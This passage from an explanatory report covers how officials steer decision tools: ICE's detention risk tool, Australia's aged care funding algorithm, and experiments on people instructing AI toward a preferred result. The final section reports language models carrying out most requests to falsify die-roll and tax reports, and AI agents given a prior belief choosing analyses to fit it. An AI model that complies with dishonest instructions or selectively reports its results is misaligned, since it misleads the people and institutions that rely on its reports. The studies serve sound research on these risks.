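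The next most common cause was drink-driving. In about 30 percent of cases that involved a drink-driving charge or conviction, supervisors refused the bond that the tool had recommended. Some field offices never offered bond to people with such a charge or conviction, while others set it at $25,000. The tool's designers planned to check the scores against ICE policy and change them if necessary, rather than ask the offices to show that the tool underestimated the danger.

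In January 2014, headquarters told field offices that it had changed the scoring to fit both ICE's priorities and the decisions staff were already making. It expected supervisors to need fewer overrides as a result.

Suppose that in 2013 a man had one conviction, two years old, for possessing cocaine. He lived with his wife, a US citizen, at their longtime address, and he had a work permit and a lawyer. The tool gave him 2 points for the conviction and counted anything up to 4 as low danger. It rated him a low flight risk because of his ties, so it recommended release. A supervisor who wanted to detain him had to override the tool and explain why.

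In 2014, the same conviction gave him 4 points, and ICE had lowered the top of the low range to 3. He was now a medium danger, so the tool left the decision to the supervisor, who could detain him without overriding it. Few people had ever scored low enough for a release recommendation, but Evans and Koulish point out that for those who had, the new rules removed both the need for an override and the duty to explain it. ICE could therefore have recorded fewer overrides even if its supervisors had kept detaining the same people.

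Some of the changes made the tool more lenient. ICE reduced the points for burglary and petty theft, gave more weight to family ties, and had the tool recommend release for people rated low danger and medium flight risk.

Koulish and Calvo conclude that staff could "reverse engineer the risk system through dissent". Neither they nor Evans and Koulish show that anyone overrode the tool to change it. The overrides were also open, so the officers and supervisors were not steering. But the result was similar, because the tool moved towards outcomes its overseers already preferred.

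Adjusting a tool to the judgement of experienced staff can be sensible. Call screeners in Allegheny County were right to disregard many faulty scores, and researchers could compare the screeners' choices with what social workers later decided. ICE seems to have made no such comparison. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the scores and the changes to them, but received none. The documents cited supervisors' decisions to justify the harsher scores, and contained no evidence that people with low ratings had gone on to commit crimes. If supervisors had been detaining people unnecessarily, a tool fitted to their decisions would also recommend unnecessary detention.

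### Changes that came from the leadership

Politicians had more influence than officers on later changes to the tool. In November 2014, President Obama announced new priorities for deportation, and in February 2015 ICE rewrote the tool to match them. Anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014 received 14 points for flight risk, though 9 were enough for a high rating. Having a lawyer no longer counted in a person's favour. The tool also stopped recommending bond.

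Koulish and Calvo see this as another step towards what punitive officers wanted. The change may have pleased those officers, but ICE's guide to the new scores listed the expected recommendations next to the president's priorities, which suggests that policy was the main reason for it. Recent arrivals were a priority for deportation, but that does not make them likely to abscond.

On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations and changed the tool to refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

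Hausman estimated the effect of this change by looking for a sudden shift in the release rate at 5 June. The people officers assessed just before that date should have been much like those they assessed just after it with the new version of the tool. A comparison of 2016 with 2018 would have mixed the effect of the software with everything else that changed under a new president. Releases, including releases on bond, fell at that date from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent.

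This is strong evidence that the change led officers to detain more people. The estimate could still be wrong if something else happened on the same day, such as a new instruction to staff. It also combines the effects of several changes, because ICE altered the flight-risk scores as well as the recommendations. Officers had already been rejecting most recommendations to release, so part of the fall probably came from cases that the tool would once have referred to a supervisor and now marked for detention.

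Officers could have compensated by overriding the tool more often. They did so only slightly more, even though it now recommended detaining many people whom it would previously have released or referred. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. A change in the other direction might have had much less effect, because staff had readily rejected the tool's recommendations to release.

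### Whether the 2017 change was legitimate

Koulish and Evans (2021) call officers' overrides subversion "from the bottom" and changes to the algorithm subversion "from the top". Their article, *Punishing with Impunity*, reports that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk. However, "subversion" is a questionable word for what the leadership did in 2017. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said it had removed the release recommendation to comply with an executive order that called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of letting people live in the community until their hearings.

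An elected government may change enforcement policy, and an agency is supposed to carry out the change. On this view, ICE's leaders were serving that government, and officers who kept releasing people as before would have been the ones resisting it. The Obama administration had also written its own priorities into the tool, so objecting only when its successor did the same would be inconsistent.

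Evans and Koulish reply that the Constitution limits what any government may do. The Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention as a way to prevent flight or danger, and Evans and Koulish argue that a tool that recommends detention for other reasons is unlawful. Hausman's results cannot settle that question. Someone who thinks the policy was lawful can still object that ICE made it by changing software without telling the public.

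### What is lost when the rules change quietly

The 2017 change became public a year later, when Reuters reported it. An ICE spokesman said officers always make the final decision. This was technically true but misleading, because officers almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. He also said the tool could still make recommendations about bond, although documents obtained by Evans and Koulish showed that ICE had removed that option in 2015. Outsiders did not have the tool's current rules, so they could not tell whether he was mistaken or ICE had changed the tool again.

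When the researchers asked for the rules in 2014, the department said it had no such records. It agreed to release them in a settlement signed the day before Trump took office in January 2017, and the researchers' lawyers were still disputing its compliance in 2018.

Rules are hard to correct when people cannot see them. The tool treated some charges related to domestic violence as requiring detention, although Congress had excluded them. As a result, ICE told some people that they could not ask a judge to review their detention when they could. Immigration judges, people in detention and their lawyers did not see the tool's results.

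A policy with a stated legal basis is easier to challenge. In July 2025, the department told ICE staff in a memo that people who had entered the country unlawfully could no longer seek bond from an immigration judge. The memo was also internal, but CBS News reported it within about a week, and it set out a legal position that courts could test. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that hundreds of federal judges have since ruled against the policy. In late September 2026, the Supreme Court seemed likely to make the final decision.

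Putting policy into a risk score can also mislead the staff who use it. A supervisor who sees "high flight risk" does not have to look at the individual factors, so she may not realise that the rating comes mainly from a date of entry. ICE's designers seem to have known that some scores did not measure risk. A drink-driving charge counted as much as the most serious crimes when the tool recommended whether to detain someone, but the designers left out the extra points when it recommended how secure the detention centre should be.

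The change also removed a way of checking ICE's decisions. When the tool could recommend release, a reviewer could count the people whom supervisors had detained despite that recommendation. After the tool stopped recommending release, that count would always be zero. The reviewer could still look for detained people with low risk ratings, but those ratings depended on scores that ICE could also change.

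### The tool in 2026

The department's inspector general found that ICE was still using the tool in 2022 and 2023, under President Biden, but not consistently. HSToday reports that officers did not complete the assessment for 33 percent of the people they detained in the 2023 fiscal year. The New York office completed all of its assessments, while the Denver office completed about a quarter. Officers in areas with low completion rates, such as Houston, said each office could "do things their way". The office that had overseen the tool closed in January 2017, and ICE had not assigned another office to oversee it.

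Over the two years, ICE released only 3 percent of the people whom the tool had recommended detaining. Staff were supposed to justify those decisions, but their explanations were inadequate in 71 percent of the cases the auditors sampled.

ICE agreed to write a formal policy for the tool and to put an office in charge of it. The inspector general has closed the policy recommendation but lists the office recommendation as open. It is unclear whether officers still use the tool in 2026. If they do, it has less influence on decisions about people who entered unlawfully, because under the 2025 policy they can leave detention during their case only if ICE itself grants them parole, whatever their risk score.

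## Aged care assessors in Australia who cannot override the algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much government funding each older Australian assessed for home care gets, and the law bars assessors from changing the result. ICE officers, by contrast, could override their risk tool but had to say why, so the agency could see where they disagreed with it. Like Australia, the European bank barred overrides, and its loan officers changed the data instead. There is very little evidence so far that Australian assessors do the same, but a software update in June 2026 has made changing the data easier.

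### How an assessment becomes a funding level

The funding comes from Support at Home, a program that pays for help with tasks such as showering and dressing so that people can stay in their homes. An assessor visits or phones the older person, fills in a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) and uses one or more of 11 standard clinical tests, such as tests of memory or mobility. The software then assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, refers them to a separate entry-level program or finds them ineligible. An *assessment delegate*, the official who signs the decision, checks the assessment and approves the result.

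The calculation has three layers, according to emails and briefings that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law (*Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool*, 2026). The first layer covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their current help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person harder to support than another with similar abilities. This layer uses regression equations, formulas that estimate a result from several factors at once. The department built the algorithm on data from about 22,000 trial assessments. It insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence, according to the Australian aged care news site HelloCare (2025), and in daily use the tool does apply fixed rules.

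The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) sets out the steps. At the bottom of each page, the assessor ticks a box to confirm that the information is correct. When she has finished, she selects "Finalise IAT", and the software shows the result only after locking her answers. She therefore can't try several sets of answers and file the best one, as the loan officers did. If she tries to recommend a different level of home support, the software displays a warning that the law does not permit it. She can still use the override button, but only to move someone to another type of care, such as a nursing home or a short-term program. The software prompts her for a reason, and the department monitors how assessors use the button.

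Assessors can also describe the person's situation in their own words, but the algorithm does not use these notes. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that the notes were still useful for writing a support plan, which helps the person decide how to use the funding (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*).

Separate rules determine how urgently the person needs a place. People get points for circumstances such as living alone (one point), having a cognitive impairment (one) and urgently needing home support (two). Four points make a case "high" priority and five make it "urgent". A woman with dementia who lives alone might get two points, making her case "medium" priority, with an estimated wait of six to seven months. If she lived with her husband, she would get one point and have an estimated wait of seven to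 eight months.

### Why the government removed the override

In a May 2025 guide, the department told assessors that they could accept or adjust the tool's results, and assessors trained on that basis. Officials said at the April hearing that the government had decided about a year before the guide, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, to remove the override.

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the hearing that when assessors had discretion, people with similar clinical needs had often received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, roughly 20 to 25 percent of the home care packages that assessors approved under the previous program were at the highest of four levels, but the share reached 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to about $4 billion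 in unspent funds.

The gap between 25 and 60 percent is good evidence of inconsistency, because needs are unlikely to differ that much between jurisdictions. The unspent money is harder to interpret. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* explains that it came to about $14,000 for each of 293,000 people, and that the old program did not limit how much they could carry forward. Some people probably did get too much, but others may have been saving for a crisis or unable to find a provider.

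Fixed rules give two people the same level if their assessors enter the same answers, but two assessors may enter different answers for the same person. Officers using Virginia's pretrial tool likewise disagreed on what counted as a job. About 24 percent of IAT assessments take place over the phone, where the assessor cannot watch the person move around the house. One carer wrote online that one of their parents had received Level 2 after a phone assessment and the other Level 7, though both were stroke survivors with similar impairments. Nobody has checked that story, but it describes the kind of inconsistency that the government wanted to eliminate.

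The government also removed the override without an independent finding that the tool could operate without one. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, mainly to consider whether the data could support a system that worked alongside funding assessments. It advised that such systems should normally run for a period before they affect anyone's funding. The scope of its review did not include whether the tool was good enough to replace a human decision-maker.

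### The case against the ban

The most specific criticism concerns dementia. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate from the official who monitors aged care reform, argues that the algorithm puts too much weight on physical ability at the start. A man with dementia may be physically able to shower but forget to turn off the hot water. If the first layer classes him as independent, his result may already be tending towards a low level before the algorithm factors in his memory. An assessor who has watched him in his bathroom can see the problem but can't raise his level.

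Critics also question the tool's accuracy. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the algorithm combines them. Errors can compound, but opposite errors can also cancel out. Human assessors make errors too, and the article acknowledges that experts disagree even when they use good tools. Its stronger point is that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the services people actually need.

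Responsibility for a poor result is unclear. When reporters asked about people who had received too little support, the department replied that the algorithm relies on what assessors enter. The independent MP Monique Ryan answered that an assessor can enter everything correctly and still get an "entirely wrong" result, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. At the April hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she could not change the outcome. An official, Julia Atkinson, said the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly.

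On that account, assessors and delegates are responsible for the inputs, but nobody who meets the client is responsible for the level the algorithm assigns. An assessor who enters honest answers has done her job even if the resulting level is too low. If she enters a false answer to get the right level, she takes the risk herself, because she has signed a confirmation that the answer is correct.

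The Inspector-General's evidence that the tool often assigns the wrong level is mostly media coverage and accounts from people in the sector. There are many of these accounts, some from experienced clinicians, but people who are satisfied with their level have little reason to contact a journalist or an inspector.

### How often reviews change the decision

An older person has 28 days to ask the department to review a decision. By the April hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests under the new law and finalised 181. In 24 of those, or 13 percent, the person received a different decision.

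The figures rose as the department worked through the backlog, and Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that it had finalised 606 of 989 requests by early June. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, another 102 had no legal standing, and the remaining 65 have no stated outcome. The department changed the decision in 22 percent of all finalised requests, but in 59 percent of the 224 where it clearly either affirmed or changed the decision.

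Neither percentage measures the tool's error rate. People ask for a review because they think their level is wrong, so their cases should contain more mistakes than average. But many people with the wrong level may be too ill to ask, or may not know they can. The department received only 170 requests in the whole previous financial year, so dissatisfaction has clearly grown, although the program and its charges changed at the same time.

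The figures also do not show whether the algorithm or the recorded answers were at fault. If reviewers must apply the same legal criteria as everyone else, they can change a level only by finding that the assessor recorded something incorrectly or left something out. Even a high rate of changed decisions would then reveal little about the problem with dementia, where the answers may be accurate and the rules at fault.

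### Whether assessors are changing their answers

The most direct public account of steering comes from a Facebook group for home care staff. According to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026), an assessor who also works as a delegate described manipulating inputs to get better results for clients. The assessor recorded only what the client could or could not do, without considering informal help such as care from relatives.

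The words HelloCare quotes are much weaker than its summary. The anonymous writer sees "some assessors not being clinically accurate in their information" and says this affects the outcome. Those assessors could be steering the tool, but they could also be careless or poorly trained, and the writer does not say whether the inaccurate answers raised or lowered the level. HelloCare's article is also openly hostile to the tool. At most, the post suggests that one delegate has noticed answers she does not trust.

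The method is plausible, though. Suppose a daughter cooks for her father every evening. The second layer of the algorithm considers how well his current help meets his needs, so an assessor who left her out could make his needs look greater. The assessor might think this is fair because the daughter is exhausted and may soon have to stop. The Wisconsin caseworkers who raised a child's ratings before an expected illness reasoned similarly.

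No stronger evidence has emerged that assessors change answers to steer the algorithm's result. The Inspector-General does not include this among the four main concerns about the assessment system, which are long waits, the algorithm and the loss of clinical judgement, the priority rules, and phone assessments. Officials at the April hearing could not say how many times delegates had challenged an outcome. The department's monitoring of the override button would not detect changed answers, because an assessor who steers the result that way does not need to press the button.

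The priority figures are weak evidence against widespread steering. In the first quarter of 2026, only 1 percent of new places went to people in the urgent category and 4.4 percent to those in the high category. If assessors were freely adding points to help clients get places sooner, those shares should be larger. But some points, such as the one for being homeless, would be hard to invent. The figures also would not show smaller moves from standard to medium, and they don't cover funding levels.

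One assessor resigned in protest at the ban, and assessors compared the process to "Russian roulette", according to HelloCare (2026). Others presumably accept results they disagree with. Caseworkers in the American state with a mandatory checklist raised or lowered scores when they could not act on their own judgement, and it would be surprising if no Australian assessor had done the same. But the study of those caseworkers involved a different tool and profession, so it can't show how common the practice is in Australia.

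### Assessments that a delegate can send back

Until June 2026, assessors could not reopen their answers after finalising them. According to the department's October 2025 briefing, a delegate could request a correction within 42 days of the decision, but by then the client had already received the wrong level. HelloCare overstated the problem when it reported that a client's only remedy for a mistake was a formal review, which could take up to 90 days.

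Since 29 June 2026, delegates have been able to return an assessment before making the decision. According to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, the assessor can then amend her answers, the software calculates a new result, and the delegate can see both results. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) adds that if the results differ, the assessor's manager decides which is more appropriate. The June edition of the user guide includes a category for assessments returned by delegates.

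The obvious benefit is that assessors can fix real mistakes. If an assessor ticked "without help" when she meant "completely unable", the client should not have to wait three months for a reviewer to notice. The same applies if a daughter phones the next day to say her father hid his falls.

However, the change also allows the assessor to run the tool a second time. Suppose an assessor asks a man with early dementia whether he can get to places beyond walking distance. He can catch a bus, but he has got lost twice. The assessor enters "without help" and the tool gives him Level 3. The delegate thinks this is too low and returns the assessment. The assessor rereads her notes, decides that "with some help" describes him better, and the tool gives him Level 4.

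Both answers are defensible, and the second may well be more accurate. As with the housing official, the change is a correction if the assessor believes the new answer and steering if she doesn't. The two stored results would look the same in either case, so a reviewer would need to know what the delegate asked for, what new information the assessor had, and whether she would still have changed the answer if doing so had lowered the level.

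Honest corrections can also distort the results if delegates look for mistakes in only one direction. Suppose that 100 assessments include ten that put a client one level too low and ten that put a client one level too high, so the average level is correct. If delegates return only the ten that look too low, and assessors fix them, the average becomes a tenth of a level too high. The loan officers' habit of rechecking failed applications but not successful ones could have had a similar effect.

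The rules for existing clients may strengthen this tendency. If a review produces a level below the client's current one, the assessor sees on-screen guidance to recommend the current level instead. This protects frail people from sudden cuts, but it also means changing answers can help these clients without putting their existing level at risk.

An assessor cannot reopen a case alone, and the delegate who returns it can see that the result has changed, which reduces the risk. The European bank's official systems, by contrast, kept only the last run. If the critics are right that the tool usually gives too little, upward corrections would also bring many people closer to the level of support they need. But the outcome would depend on which delegate handled the case, and the government banned overrides to prevent that inconsistency.

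Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a "workaround" that spares the department from admitting there is a problem. It is also a workaround in Alter's sense. Staff who think the algorithm is wrong still cannot replace its level with another, but they now have an official way to look for answers that produce a different level. When the answers are accurate and the rules are at fault, only a false or strained answer will help the client. The change therefore works best for data-entry mistakes, and staff are most tempted to give false or strained answers in the cases that most worry clinicians.

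### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the new review route

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result. Only the governing Labor Party voted against it. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost between $6 billion and $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated. A cost that large would make sense only if assessors mostly used the power to raise levels. The old program gives some reason to expect that, but the estimate cannot show whether the higher levels would be justified.

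Rae instead promised a process for a "small number of people" whose needs the tool does not capture. A delegate would refer the case to the head of the department, who could use discretion. This would be much closer to an override than the June change, because the assessor could leave her honest answers in place and someone else could openly depart from the result. The government expects the process to start in January 2027, for exceptional circumstances. If it is slow or hard to use, staff will still have a reason to change the answers.

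The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the public could not tell how an assessor's answers produced a result. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The commission had recommended that agencies explain automated decisions clearly, tell people how to challenge them, and publish the rules the software follows, and that a dedicated body monitor and audit such systems.

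The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. It defended the algorithm by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed later changes. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

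These findings concern fairness and openness. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so the report supports the case for an override but does not show how many people need one. An independent review of the funding and priority rules, due in the first half of 2027, may help answer that question.

In an interim report, a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The committee found that flawed scoring causes severe delays and pushes people into hospitals and nursing homes too early. Scoring probably causes only part of the delay, because 100,191 people had already been assessed and were waiting for a place at the end of March 2026. Better scores would mainly change their order in the queue unless the government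 also funded more places. Yesil adds that an override would not repair the algorithm.

An override could, however, help repair the algorithm by showing where clinicians think its rules fail, as supervisors' overrides did at ICE. The Australian department has set aside $18.1 million to review and refine its algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*, but under the ban it cannot count how often assessors would have chosen another level. If some assessors have been adjusting their answers, the department will also be refining the algorithm with inaccurate data about clients. The 2024–25 assessments avoid that particular problem because they predate the ban.

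### Whether publishing the rules helps scrutiny or steering

The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Before that, the law had set out the algorithm's first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but could not yet tell whether the published details would let independent specialists recalculate a person's level.

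Publishing the rules should make the algorithm easier to scrutinise. A geriatrician could enter the details of a typical dementia patient and see whether the algorithm treats him as independent. A client who received Level 3 could see which answer kept her below Level 4 and check whether it was true. An assessor could also use the rules to work out which answer to change, as happened in Colombia after local officials learned the formula for a poverty score.

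The priority rules already show both effects. Because the law lists the points, the Inspector-General could explain how hard it is to reach the urgent category. In June the government gave people with motor neurone disease enough points to qualify. Anyone who reads the list can also see that a client with three points needs only one more to become high priority.

Knowing the formula is more useful to an assessor than it would have been to a loan officer, because the officer could find the cut-off by trial and error, while the assessor has to commit to her answers before she sees the result. An assessor who knows the formula can work out in advance which answers will produce the level she wants, and get it on the first run. The log would then contain no second result for a delegate or auditor to question.

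Keeping the formula secret would not stop assessors from steering the result for long. An assessor who completes hundreds of assessments can learn which answers matter, and in June 2026 the department began giving assessors more information about how their answers affect the result. An older person usually sees only her own result, so secrecy hinders clients and outside experts more than experienced staff. The worst arrangement would be a partial release that shows which answers raise the level but does not let anyone outside the department reproduce the calculation. This would help assessors steer the result without letting outside experts test whether the levels are right.

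## Experiments on people who instruct AI towards a preferred result

The Australian algorithm does not use an assessor's free-text notes, and it always returns the same funding level for the same answers. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce new text, takes the notes as input, including their wording. It can produce different recommendations from identical notes, and it can write a persuasive page of reasons for any of them.

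Suppose the housing office replaces its scoring tool with a language model that reads the official's interview notes and recommends who should go on the priority list. She could write that the man "slept outdoors for about ten nights last month", or that he "had nowhere to go and spent about ten nights outdoors in the last month alone". The second version makes his case sound more urgent, but both are true, so an auditor who compared the notes with the facts would find nothing to correct.

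The same change in wording can affect AI models differently. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery for which the best course of action is often unclear. The researchers varied whose point of view the prompt took and how much emotion it expressed. When the prompt expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude hedged in 19.4 percent of cases but did not switch to a different treatment. No version of the prompt consistently brought the models closer to the specialists' consensus. An overseer who wants a particular answer may therefore have to learn what works on the model her employer has chosen.

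### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which is about auditing the brands that models recommend, compares each query to the roll of a die. An overseer who dislikes an answer can resubmit the same prompt and may get a different one.

If each independent run gives the preferred answer with probability *p*, the chance that *n* runs all fail to give it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of getting it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.2, that chance is about 0.67 for five runs and 0.89 for ten.

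The formula holds only if the 0.2 applies to the particular case being rerun. A model might recommend priority for one applicant in five but always pick the same applicants, in which case rerunning the others would not change their results. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which they are not within a single conversation, because the earlier answers become part of the input. A deployer can also remove most of the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, and an overseer who wanted a different answer would then have to try different wording.

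A log that keeps only the final answer doesn't show how officials got it. Suppose half of the applicants deserve priority, and the model recommends it in 80 percent of runs for those who do and 20 percent of runs for those who don't. If officials run the model once, four in five of its recommendations for priority are right. If they run it up to five times and file the first recommendation for priority, they will get one for nearly every deserving applicant and for 67 percent of the others, so only about three in five are right. A reviewer who sees only that recommendation in each file would trust it too much.

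Comparing the inputs would not help her, because an official can rerun a language model without changing any of them. The European bank's loan officers, by contrast, had to change a figure to get a new score.

Repeated runs can also make a result more reliable, if someone decides in advance how to combine them. If the office always ran the model five times and took the majority answer, an answer with a probability of 0.2 would be chosen only about 6 percent of the time. An official who preferred that answer and could pick from the same five runs would have a 67 percent chance of getting it.

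### Vague goals and dishonest reports

An overseer can also tell the model what she wants. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines how people do this when lying earns them money. Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents whatever the die had shown.

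In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple computer program to do it. There were three ways of instructing the program.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
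| Training data | Chose example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people gave almost the same percentages, although participants could choose whether to use the program, and about half did. The first study is closer to the situation of overseers who must use an AI system, because participants assigned to the program had to use it.

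Köbis and colleagues call the person who gives the instructions the principal, because the program acts on her behalf. A principal who writes rules has to write something like "when the die shows two, report six", which is plainly an order to lie. When she turns a dial towards profit, she sets a goal that sounds legitimate and leaves the program to work out the false reports. She can then say she did not know how the program would reach that goal, and she may half believe it. The researchers argue that this reduces the moral discomfort of cheating, including the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest.

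An official who tells a model to "find the strongest case for this applicant" has taken over the role of principal from the public body she works for. This instruction is easier to give than an order to exaggerate because it would be proper in an advocate's office.

The 15 percent figure probably overstates the effect of vagueness. Participants counted as fully honest only if they set the dial to maximum accuracy, so a setting one notch away counted as partial cheating. A dial marked "maximize profit" may also suggest that the experimenters approve of seeking profit. However, the main result held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, and a separate test with different dial labels gave similar results. People also cheated more when they gave the machine explicit rules than when they reported in person. The researchers had not predicted this, and vagueness cannot explain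 it. Having a machine make the false report may by itself make some people more willing to cheat.

### Requests that a person might refuse

The programs in the first two studies were not language models. In a third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary English for both an AI model and a human agent. By the participants' own account, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Outside raters put the share at 40 percent. The researchers found no evidence that participants requested more cheating from the AI than from the human agent.

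Typing a request to a language model did not encourage cheating the way the dial had. A request in ordinary English can still be as vague as a dial setting. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

The bigger difference was in how often the agents complied. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned money for following the instructions. The researchers also gave the instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then repeated the experiment with a tax task, in which participants who hid income took money from the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating. The models carried out about 95 percent in the die-roll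 task and 60 percent in the tax task.

An official who asks a colleague to falsify a form risks being refused or reported. Language models seem to remove much of that risk. The four models tested are now old, though, and newer ones may refuse more often. The researchers reduced cheating most by ending each instruction with a sentence that forbade misreporting the die rolls under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness worked well only on GPT-4, the oldest of the four.

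Better refusals would not stop every kind of steering, because a model can refuse only what it can identify as dishonest. In the experiment, the model's input included both the true roll and an instruction to report something else. But the housing official's notes would not reveal that she chose the more dramatic of two true sentences, or that she is running the model for the fifth time.

### Choosing the model and the prompt

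People can also get a preferred result by choosing which agent, model or prompt to use. When Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent based on its past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a researcher can influence the result by choosing among models and prompts that all look reasonable.

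Social scientists increasingly use language models to label large collections of text. For example, a researcher might have a model mark each sentence in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. If the model mislabels enough sentences, the test can give the wrong answer.

Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts for each task. They used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. They set the temperature to zero, so the differences came from the model and the prompt rather than from random variation between runs.

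A researcher who picks one reasonable combination in good faith can still reach a wrong conclusion. The average risk was about 31 percent for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest. These errors are accidental, because the researcher did not know which result her choice would produce, and a different choice might have led to the opposite error.

A researcher can deliberately try combinations until one gives the result she wants. Where the human labels showed no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one in 94.4 percent of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3 percent. These percentages describe what a determined researcher could do. The study did not measure how many researchers do it.

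The two sets of figures are compatible because a researcher needs only one of at least 90 combinations to err in the direction she wants. Five runs can turn a probability of 0.2 into 0.67 for the same reason. The researcher can then publish one model, one prompt and a significant result, and her paper will look like an honest researcher's.

The paper's headline figures depend on a free choice among 18 models, some of them very weak, as well as on the wording of prompts. Its summary therefore overstates the effect of wording when it says that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to make almost anything look significant. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still invent a difference in 69.7 percent of cases and hide one in 68.1 percent. An overseer whose employer provides a single model should have less room to do this. But errors were most common in results close to the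 threshold for statistical significance, where the risk of a false finding approached 70 percent and where an overseer has most reason to look for a different answer.

### Reasons written after the decision

Once the housing official has the recommendation she wants, she can ask the model to justify it. Officials have always been able to write their reasons after making up their minds, but a language model can write them faster and often more fluently. It can also write an equally fluent case for refusing the applicant.

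Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether readers would notice when a conclusion followed a prior belief. They used AI agents, which are models that can write and run code. They gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and asked all of them to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report.

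Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing conclusions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' conclusions was 72 percent as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views who used the same data. Scrambling the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes narrowed the gap between the agents but did not eliminate it.

The bias built up gradually. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap grew as each agent decided what to try next, and again when it chose which result to report. When two agents got almost the same negative result, the one with the anti-immigration belief treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and proposed a further adjustment. Either response could appear in a respectable paper. The caseworkers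 in Douglas County similarly looked for faults only in the scores they disagreed with.

An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 reports as free of major errors, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they read. The experts often disagreed with each other, so a pass is not a strong guarantee of quality. The reviewers saw a summary of only one of the 100 analyses, so they could not judge how selectively the agent had chosen it. Each set of 100 analyses took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

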